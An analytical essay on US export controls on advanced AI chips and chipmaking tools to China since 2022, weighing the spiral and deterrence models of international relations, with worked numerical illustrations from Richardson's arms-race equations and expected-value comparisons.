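# Do US chip controls on China provoke a spiral or deter? Two models from international relations, tested against Chinese behavior since 2022

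## What has the United States withheld from China, and why is its effect disputed?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines and software needed to make them. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both pursued this policy, called chip denial for short, tightening it at some times and easing it at others. Experts disagree about how it affects Chinese behavior. Some expect a firm refusal to discourage China from dangerous moves. Others expect it to alarm China's leaders, who will then build faster and retaliate. Scholars of international relations have argued since the Cold War over whether pressure restrains a rival (the deterrence model) or provokes it (the spiral model).

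### The chips, and the few firms that can make them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. A laptop's processor has a few powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions, while an AI chip has thousands of small cores that do the same arithmetic on different numbers. This suits modern AI because a model is an enormous table of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying them by numbers that represent the user's input. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, or GPUs, which did similar arithmetic for video games. The best known are made by Nvidia, a Californian company. Memory matters nearly as much as arithmetic because a processor can't compute while it waits for data, so chipmakers mount stacks of fast "high-bandwidth memory" right beside the processor.

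Training a leading model takes many chips, because it means adjusting all the parameters again and again until the model's output improves. Meta used about 31 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A single H100 would have needed some 3,500 years. Meta ran up to 16,384 of them together, and because chips working together must constantly exchange results, the speed of the links between them also matters. Answering users takes computing too, so a company with many customers permanently needs a large stock of chips. The total computing power that a company or country can draw on, known in the field as compute, is therefore a rough measure of what it can attempt.

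A government can withhold these chips because only a few firms design them, make them and supply the equipment. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips but own no factories; TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all their advanced products. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds them. (In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's license to send one to China lapse.) Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms supply the machines that coat and develop the silicon wafers. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sell much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers. Each of these firms has spent decades on its specialty, and a buyer it turns away has few other suppliers.

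The United States controls foreign firms' exports through the "foreign direct product rule", which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. A Taiwanese factory that uses American tools may therefore need a US license to supply a Chinese customer. Washington still prefers that allies cooperate willingly. When it extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, Japan and the Netherlands obtained exemptions. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memorandum, reported that both were expected to announce related controls of their own in exchange.

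### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, has changed course several times. The main dates:

- October 7, 2022: first broad limits on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
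- October 17, 2023: a stricter test for chips, and worldwide coverage of Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, in the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).
- December 2, 2024: controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, in the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).
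- April 2025: a license requirement for Nvidia's H20, a chip built to satisfy the earlier limits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025); in July Nvidia said that Washington had promised to grant the licenses.
- May 13, 2025: an end to the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's unenforced plan for licensing chips worldwide, in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
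- January 13, 2026: case-by-case review for Nvidia's much stronger H200, in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- November 2026: limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries' data centers, in the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

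The chip limits rely on a score called "total processing performance," which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score near 15,800. In 2022 the bureau set the threshold at 4,800 but restricted only chips that also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower links. In 2023 the bureau dropped link speed from the test and restricted any chip that crossed either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, meaning performance for a given area of silicon. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores only about 2,400. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the limits by replacing a presumption of denial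 with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, provided, among other conditions, that the exporter ships China no more than half as many units of the product as it has shipped to American customers.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are arguably more important in the long run than controls on chips, since a country with the right machines can make its own chips. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for items going to Chinese factories that make processors at the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or finer (the number is a trade label, and a smaller one means denser circuits), with similar cut-offs for memory chips. The bureau would normally deny licenses to supply Chinese-owned factories, but would decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. The same rule barred Americans, wherever they worked, from supporting advanced Chinese production without a license.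 In December 2024 the bureau added 140 names, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, to the Entity List, a register of organizations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without government permission.

The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies from renting time on American chips outside China, for example in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the limit at an aggregate score of 12 million in one data center or a linked group of them, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Above that limit, anyone who knowingly supplies the chips for use by companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo needs a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those for qualifying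 American-owned buyers. Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026) links the rule's introduction to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Washington may tighten its controls further. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on November 29 that it would tighten them again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported his remark and the view of Chinese analysts that tighter controls could partly constrain the country's access to computing power. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend toward wider controls over the four years, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems right, but there were also cases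 of easing, which are useful for comparing how China responds when controls loosen and when they tighten.

### What Washington has said it wants

The first official aim was military. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to commit human rights abuses. A year later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo insisted that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications". She also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. That policy makes the focus hard to maintain, because the same chip can run a shopping chatbot or plan military supply routes. If American officials cannot tell how a chip will be used, they can keep it from the army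 only by keeping it from civilian companies too.

Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, had already stated a broader aim in a speech on technology strategy. In the prepared text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he recalled that the United States had once used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough and that, for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ..." On a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy improves as American chips improve, but if Washington wants the largest lead it can get, the limit stays fixed and the gap grows every year.

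Sullivan did not mention China by name in that passage, but according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), Commerce officials cited his phrase as the new approach that the controls reflected, at a public briefing on October 13, six days after they issued the rules. By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security was listing two primary objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second objective concerns an industry, even if officials justified it on military grounds. The Trump administration's rule of January 2026 looks like a partial return to the sliding scale. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in the bureau's announcement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and that H200 sales under controlled conditions would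 strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

### Two readings of the same policy

In the spiral model's account, China's leaders mainly want to be safe and prosperous. They learn that a stronger country means to keep them as far behind as it can in a technology that their factories and army will both need. They cannot be sure that Washington wants only to protect itself, and Sullivan's speech would not have reassured them, since he also praised the export controls on Russia as a tool that could "impose costs on adversaries". So they invest heavily in their own chips and look for something that Americans need and China can withhold. Americans, who think of their controls as defensive, see a hostile build-up and tighten the controls, which seems to justify China's fear. The model's adherents would keep the controls narrow, say plainly where they stop, and sell China some chips to ease tensions.

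In the deterrence model, by contrast, China's leaders set out to overtake the United States before any chip rule gave them a reason to. In the 2022 announcement, Commerce official Thea Rozman Kendler pointed to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which Beijing had published in 2017. Sullivan spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". Such a government might give up its plans if it expects them to fail, but not in response to goodwill. It has less reason to take military risks if its army is short of computing power, and less reason to press Washington if it expects no concessions. If Washington sells it better chips in the hope of calm, it will conclude that pressure works and ask for more. The model therefore implies that Washington should keep the controls, close their loopholes and tolerate Beijing's complaints.

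The advice conflicts because the same act can have opposite effects, depending on China's motives. Licensing H200 exports reassures China if fear drives its policy but encourages it if ambition does. A new Chinese chip factory wouldn't settle which motive is at work, because either one would lead China to build it.

Washington's debate at the end of 2026 was similar, though the two sides talked more about leads and dependence than about fear. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, places the AI developer Anthropic and many "tech hawks" on one side. They hold that the United States has a short time to use its compute advantage before AI systems can build their own successors, and that it can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. On the other side are Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others who think tighter controls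 would speed China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

Rhodium Group also estimated the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. Under a looser policy, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, with H200 sales withdrawn, it is 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows weakly, but falls to 5 to 1 if it grows strongly. The benefit of strict enforcement therefore depends largely on whether the controls themselves make Chinese production grow. If they do not, strict enforcement raises the 2030 ratio from 5 to 1 to 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows weakly, or from 3 to 1 to 5 to 1 if it grows strongly. But if strict enforcement turns weak growth into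 strong growth, as Huang's side believes, the 2030 ratio is 5 to 1 under either policy, and the United States will have given up the sales without increasing its lead that year.

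## How do the spiral and deterrence models explain conflict?

The argument over chips repeats a much older one about why states go to war. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out both the spiral and deterrence models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Stephen Van Evera restated that chapter for students in lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. He treats the models as opposite in content but alike in structure, since each traces war to a policy that a government adopts because it expects the other side to behave better, when the policy makes the other side behave worse.

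In the spiral model, punishment leads to conflict. A government threatens or penalizes a rival and waits for it to comply. The rival, angered or frightened, widens its aims or grows readier to use force. The government decides that its first penalty was too mild and adds another, so two states with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, concessions lead to conflict. The rival believes that its threats extracted them, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the government finally stops conceding and warns the rival, the rival does not believe the warning and goes too far.

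Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer by political scientists, gives the usual examples. Germany built up its navy before the First World War to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests, but Britain responded by building more ships and moving closer to France. At Munich in 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain let Adolf Hitler take the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, and Hitler concluded that Britain would not fight for its allies.

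Rewards and threats do not always have opposite effects. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, some rivals may respond well to both and others badly to both, and the choice between them is critical only when one would help and the other would harm. China might also build its chip industry at much the same pace whatever Washington did, in which case neither model would explain the build-up, however large it was.

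### How fear feeds on itself

Many spirals begin with a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, even if neither wants conflict. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022). *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) contrasts the dilemma with a householder putting bars on the windows, which threatens only burglars. Britain, however, depended on trade and needed a navy strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' colonies. British ministers saw the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but often overlooked that their own fleet already threatened German trade. There was no world government to guarantee either side's good behavior, and even a peaceful cabinet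 could not bind its successors.

Some spirals start differently. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* sorts them by what goes wrong, and in the type it calls tragic, nobody makes a mistake. A state takes measures it knows will threaten others, expecting a hostile response, because it sees no other way to be safe. Better understanding would not help, because both sides already understand the situation.

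Other spirals result from mistakes. Some governments overestimate how well threats work because they believe that states usually give in to pressure ("bandwagon"), although states more often resist it ("balance"). Van Evera says Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay made this mistake, and he proposes teaching leaders how states usually respond. Other governments misunderstand a rival's interests and harm them without knowing it. In 1950 American troops in Korea advanced toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, because Washington failed to see that China had a vital interest in keeping them away. A government that makes this second mistake sees the rival's response as unprovoked malice and hits back harder. It needs to study the rival's perspective and stop whitewashing its own past.

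The chip controls could fit any of these descriptions. If American officials foresaw in 2022 that China would respond with a crash program, and judged the lead worth it, any resulting spiral was tragic. If they expected Beijing to abandon advanced chips, they overestimated what threats could achieve. If they thought China would accept the controls as a narrow military precaution, they misread its interests. Clearer explanations from Washington could help only in that last case.

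Jervis shows how a government's misreading of its rival can go uncorrected. If the government is sure its rival knows it to be peaceful, it will take any objection as evidence of aggressive intent. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty that founded NATO, the Western military alliance. Acheson agreed, and quoted the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Neither man allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack. By the 1970s, Jervis observed, most American decision makers thought such fear was at least possible.

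Rational states can spiral even without such blindness, as Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Jervis had noted that governments unsure of a rival's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser objects that this is faulty logic, because if frightened and ambitious states would buy the same weapons, a rival cannot infer motives from the purchase alone. He draws a better explanation from the game theorist Andrew Kydd. Suppose Chinese leaders think the United States might feel safe from China and want nothing from others. Such a country would have no reason to impose controls, so once Washington imposes them, Beijing can rule out that possibility and should consider a hostile United States more likely. This reasoning is correct, but Beijing may still be wrong about American motives if Washington acted out of fear.

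### When concessions are safe

Van Evera's MIT OpenCourseWare notes list four conditions that help decide between rewards and threats. An important one is the rival's aims. An aggressor usually knows that it is one, assumes that others know it too, and takes a concession for weakness. But some aggressors do not see themselves that way. Van Evera cites "neurotic Wilhelmine states", named after the Kaiser's Germany, which forget each act of aggression as soon as it is over. Concessions may be safer with them. Another condition is the legitimacy of the rival's claim, because giving in to an illegitimate one sets a wider precedent. The rival's own opinion of its claim also affects how it will take a refusal.

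Van Evera's other conditions concern power. A strong state is more likely than a weak one to think that its threats, rather than the justice of its case, won a concession. Some concessions are also cumulative, meaning they add to the rival's power to take more. He warns that the rival's aims will then grow with its means.

The conditions about power seem to favor denying China advanced chips. China is strong, and every advanced processor it buys adds to a stock it can use for years. But conceding chips is less dangerous than conceding territory, because chips age and the seller can withhold the next generation. The legitimacy of China's claim is harder to judge, because Beijing can present it as a customer's wish to buy commercial goods and Washington can present it as a rival's wish to buy military power. The models cannot establish whether China is a security seeker or a revisionist state,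 which has to be judged from its leaders' words and record.

A state may also be both afraid and ambitious. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that Jervis's models leave out several kinds of adversary. He separated greed, meaning a desire to expand for reasons other than safety, from insecurity. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. In his view, the most important omission is the state that is both greedy and insecure. Threats make such a state more afraid and concessions tempt it, so a government facing it has to be firm without threatening it more than necessary. That tends to count against offensive military plans, though Glaser does not rule them out in every case.

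Jervis's models mostly explain a rival's behavior by what its leaders learn, rightly or wrongly, about the other side. Glaser adds that a policy can also shift the balance of power inside the rival country. Chip denial might, for example, strengthen Chinese officials and companies that already wanted self-reliance, even if no top leader changed their views.

Some scholars doubt that fear deserves so much attention. Randall Schweller has argued that where a greedy state exists, there is no security dilemma, because other states are right to fear it. Glaser disagrees, and the disagreement matters for policy. In *Fear Factor* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), he writes that the standard prescription for a greedy China is to strengthen American military advantages, communicate resolve, and adopt economic policies that weaken China. If China is insecure, those measures may make it more dangerous.

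Glaser warned against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory in general, the study of how threats discourage action. The general theory leaves open how expansionist the adversary is and how it will interpret a concession, while the model makes specific assumptions about both. It assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender and knows that the defender wants only to keep what it has. It also assumes that the adversary reads concessions as weakness, and that backing down on one issue damages the defender's credibility on all the others. Someone can reject all these assumptions about China and still believe that the United States can deter an attack on Taiwan. If China bought American chips and made no new demands, that would weaken the case for the model but not for deterrence in general.

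### Attack, defense and chips with two uses

Arming for safety does not always frighten other states, or peace would be rarer than it is. Jervis explained the variation by two conditions, the first of which is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. The advantage also depends on cost. If a dollar's worth of defenses can offset more than a dollar's worth of attacking forces, a threatened state can restore its safety with a smaller build-up than the one that alarmed it. Its rival then needs a still smaller response, and the exchange dies down. Before 1914 European leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so they responded sharply to each other's military budgets, and each general staff wanted to move first. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns gave defense the advantage.

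Jervis's other condition is whether anyone can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. A fixed fort cannot invade a neighbor, so a peaceful state can build forts and be recognized as peaceful. Missiles were a harder case during the Cold War. Those on land could hit cities in retaliation, but could also destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack. Submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not the weapon for hunting other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other's. Jervis combined his conditions into four "worlds":

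| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous; Europe before 1914 came close | A security dilemma, but a milder one; most of history |
| **Attack and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

Chips belong in the upper row because their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Jervis remarked that a new transport route alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, since only an army could want it. An order for AI chips always has a commercial explanation, and inspecting the chips would not reveal their use. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, considers both how easily a technology's military uses can be told from its civilian ones and how far it is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy.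 The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Where a technology matters to the whole economy, governments do not want to limit its valuable civilian uses.

The Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that the buyer's country matters as much as the product. Private firms that answer to the state cannot easily refuse to hand over technology, and where civilian and military industries are closely linked, each can probably get the other's technology. Since the 1990s, the United States had approved exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help the military. Kot finds that U.S. officials became less confident in this distinction as Xi Jinping's government drew companies and the armed forces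 closer together, and that they turned from checking individual buyers to restricting exports to the whole country. Kot acknowledges that the thesis rests on one case, and a wish to hold back China's economy would also have led to broader limits.

Chinese officials have the same difficulty judging American intentions. A rule meant to weaken China's military looks the same as one meant to stunt its economy if both block the same chips. Beijing could have believed either of two statements that Kot quotes: Commerce Secretary Raimondo's assurance in November 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", or an analyst's verdict that the new controls would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer".

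The balance between attack and defense is much harder to apply to chips, because AI might help a missile find a ship or help the ship shoot the missile down. Placing chips in the left or right column of Jervis's table is therefore a guess. Jervis could not reach a firm judgment even about the tanks and anti-tank missiles of his own day, after analysts had seen both used in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

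### Illustration 1: an arms race in two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the spiral into mathematics. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The terms ky and lx are each country's reaction to the other's arms, and k and l measure how strong that reaction is. The terms ax and by stand for fatigue, the burden of a country's existing arms, which slows further growth. The terms g and h are grievances, which push each country to arm regardless of what the other does.

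Arms stop growing when both rates are zero. At that point, x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), and y has a matching formula. The point is stable, meaning that countries near it move toward it, when fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl).

If two identical countries start from nothing, with a = b = 1, g = h = 1 and k = l = 0.5, then ab is 1, kl is 0.25, and the formula gives 1.5/0.75, or 2 each. At that level, each country's reaction adds 1, its grievance adds 1 and its fatigue takes away 2. Each country reaches about 1.8 after five units of time and 1.99 after ten.

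If both countries become more nervous but no greedier, so that k = l = 1.2 and nothing else changes, reaction outweighs fatigue at every level, because kl is 1.44 while ab is still 1. Each country's arms reach 8.6 after five units of time, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty.

Even countries that would disarm if left alone can end up in an arms race. With g = h = −1 and k = l still at 1.2, their arms decline if both start with 4 but grow without limit if both start with 6. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of Florida State University course notes, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness". He also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the size of the other's. Arms levels always stabilize in that version, and he thought it inadequate on its own because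 real arms races do occur.

The variables can represent different kinds of weapons. Smith gives the example of a race between castle builders and the makers of siege equipment. For chips, x could be the severity of American controls and y the effort China puts into replacing American technology. Richardson also subtracted trade from arms because he considered exports to a rival a form of cooperation. By that measure, the United States raises its x when it stops selling chips to China, just as it would by buying more missiles.

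Richardson tested the equations on the combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Growth sped up as the total rose, almost exactly as his equations predict. But the fit rests on only four data points, and Smith notes that arms can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as the influence of a military industry, with neither country reacting to the other. Later researchers found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They help analysts ask whether each side's reaction is larger or smaller than what provoked it, but they cannot show that either side reacted to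 the other.

### Illustration 2: supplying a rival whose aims are unknown

Even governments that deliberate have to choose without knowing what kind of rival they face. Jervis describes the choice as a comparison of expected values, in which a government multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each option. Suppose Washington must either supply China with a batch of advanced chips or deny them, and values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented.

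| | China is a security seeker | China is a revisionist state |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply** | 3 | −4 |
| **Deny** | 0 | 1 |

Supplying chips to a security seeker brings sales and calmer relations (worth 3), while supplying a revisionist state strengthens it and invites new demands (−4). Denial forgoes the gains in the first case (0) and protects the American lead in the second (1). If p is the probability that China is a security seeker, supplying is worth 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, and denying is worth 1 − p. Supplying is therefore better when p exceeds 5/8, or 62.5%. At even odds, Washington should deny the chips, since denying is worth 0.5 and supplying −0.5. At 80%, it should supply them, since supplying is worth 1.6 and denying 0.2.

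So two officials can agree that China is more likely than not a security seeker and still disagree about sales, because one puts the chance at 55% and the other at 70%. They can also agree on the chance but disagree about the values in the table. The table assigns zero to denying chips to a security seeker, which assumes no spiral. If denial would frighten such a China into retaliating, and that outcome is worth −2, the threshold for selling falls to 50%. Selling weaker chips also changes the threshold. If Washington loses only 1 by supplying a revisionist state, and the other values stay as they were in the original table, it should sell whenever p exceeds 40%.

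Jervis recommended breaking a large transaction into small ones so that each side can see how the other behaves before it risks more, and a single betrayal does little harm. Washington can do this with chip sales by licensing them in batches. This approach works less well if the first batches already help a hostile army, or if Beijing behaves well only until it has enough chips.

The sum also treats a rival as either frightened or ambitious, so Glaser's state that is both greedy and insecure would need its own column. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because Glaser observed in a 1992 article that planning for a rival with both motives can lead to the same policy as planning for one whose motives are unknown.

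Estimating p is a harder problem. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis warned that one can rarely tell from behavior alone whether a state acts from fear or ambition. Western leaders took North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as proof that Joseph Stalin would run high risks to expand. Later evidence indicated that he approved it only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Motives can even differ from one step of a plan to the next. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the West over Berlin, which looks like ambition. But his aim in Berlin may have been to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which looks like fear.

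An arms build-up is also a poor clue to which model applies. Glaser points out in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that arming is sometimes a state's best way to protect itself, so a race does not prove that anyone blundered. Evidence of ambition refutes the spiral model only if the ambition came from something other than insecurity. Jervis thought that a true security seeker would regret the conflict and welcome measures to stabilize it, but would suspect that the other side's friendly gestures were tricks. He added that some security seekers cannot be reassured, because they fear a shift in power that no promise can stop. He looked to the archives for an answer about the Cold War but did not expect a clear one, since historians with far more documents still disagree about 1914.

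## Can withholding chips deter, and what would count as evidence?

Most of the chip controls lack the assurance a deterrent threat needs, that the target can avoid harm by complying, although supporters of chip denial often describe it as deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, used the example "One more step and I shoot." The threat works only if the listener believes that he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise he has no reason to stop.

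In October 2022 Washington listed the chips and machines that China could not get without a license, but it did not say what Beijing could do to regain access. When Washington eased the controls in January 2026, it set conditions for exporters but none for the Chinese government's conduct. Kevin Hassett's November 2026 warning about chips reaching China was closer to a deterrent threat, because he said what would lead to tighter controls. Even then, a smuggler acting without Beijing's knowledge could trigger them.

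### Blocking a rival or changing its mind

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling separated brute force from coercion. A country uses brute force when it takes or blocks something by superior strength, whatever the enemy wants, and coercion when it hurts or threatens the enemy to get it to choose differently. Prison can serve either purpose. A government that wants only to keep criminals off the streets succeeds when it locks up many of them, while one that wants to frighten people out of crime succeeds when it has to lock up few.

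Schelling counted denying access among the things a strong country can do by brute force, and the chip controls are mostly of that kind. Washington does not need Beijing's consent to keep a lithography machine out of a Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2024 that it aimed to impair China's own chip industry, a result it hoped to produce directly. The policy could succeed on those terms, by keeping Chinese computing power low, without deterring anyone.

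The same rule may coerce a company but only obstruct a government. Schelling noticed this about the bombing of London in 1940, which terrified residents but could be treated by Winston Churchill as lost working hours. A Chinese cloud company that fears the Entity List might turn down an army contract, while Beijing sees the list as one more obstacle to get around.

Cutting off supplies can coerce governments too. In 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against American wishes and announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as hostile. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they withdrew.

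Schelling coined the word compellence for pressure meant to make a rival change something it is already doing. He thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence, because "stop where you are" is a clear order while "go back" leaves open how far. The side applying the pressure has to set a deadline, say how much is enough, and be able to stop once the rival complies. It also has to convince the rival that it won't follow up with another demand.

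De Gaulle could restore his supplies by leaving the valley Truman had named. A Chinese leader who wanted to satisfy Washington would not know what to give up. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead has no stopping point, since any Chinese progress that America does not match shrinks it.

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, describes the controls as an offensive policy that imposes steep costs on China and forces it into difficult trade-offs. It models them as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then chooses its best response. The model captures the pressure on China well, but if China cannot remove the costs by complying, its best response is to adapt, for example by building substitutes.

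### Denial, punishment and the value of peace

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, made a distinction much like Schelling's. He wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's "intentions", whereas defense reduces the enemy's "capability" to do harm. Yamashita quotes the passage in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder tried to combine the two ideas in a single framework.

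He also divided deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it unlikely to succeed, as a strong army on the border does. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the rival if it acts, as a nuclear arsenal does. Yamashita, a Japanese air force colonel, drew on Snyder's 1959 monograph to compare them. Punishment threatens more damage, but the rival has more reason to doubt that it will come, because the punisher may hesitate for fear of retaliation. Snyder admitted that no sharp line separates the two. A hard-fought defense, for example, also punishes the attacker by killing its soldiers.

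In *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009), the political scientist Gary Schaub explains both kinds of deterrence in terms of expected value. An adversary compares the expected value of acting with that of holding back. Denial lowers the gains it expects from acting, and punishment raises the losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing values a successful attack on Taiwan at 10, a failed attack at −6 and continued peace at 0. With an even chance of success, attacking is worth 2, so Beijing attacks. If a shortage of chips cuts the chance of success to 35%, attacking is worth −0.4, so Beijing holds back. If the chance stays even but Beijing expects sanctions that lower the value of an attack by 3, whether it succeeds or fails, attacking is worth −1, so Beijing again holds back.

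The value of peace matters as much as the value of attacking. An American military document that Schaub discusses says deterrence should include convincing the adversary that restraint will lead to "an acceptable outcome". A fort doesn't harm a neighboring country that keeps its army at home, but chip denial harms China every day, whether or not China attacks anyone. If the controls lower the value of peace from 0 to −1 in the example, an attack worth −0.4 becomes the better choice, even though it will probably fail.

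### Four things that "denial deters" can mean

Some people who say chip denial deters China mean that an army short of computing power is less likely to win a war and so less likely to start one. This is deterrence by denial in Snyder's sense, and it does not depend on any offer to lift the controls. It works only if advanced chips matter in the fighting, the controls are tight enough to leave the armed forces short of them, and Chinese commanders know about the shortage and take it seriously.

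China's military may need few chips directly. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy in Biden's White House and later joined Anthropic. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he conceded that nuclear modeling and weapons design do not use enough chips for export controls to affect them much. He was more worried about the AI and cyber services that Chinese cloud companies could sell to the armed forces. The controls have to stop the companies from building those services, which is a much larger task than keeping a few thousand chips out of weapons laboratories.

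The Cold War offers some precedent. From 1949 the United States and its allies withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the China controls, cites a Defense Department official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Even so, the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades. According to the study, the effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain.

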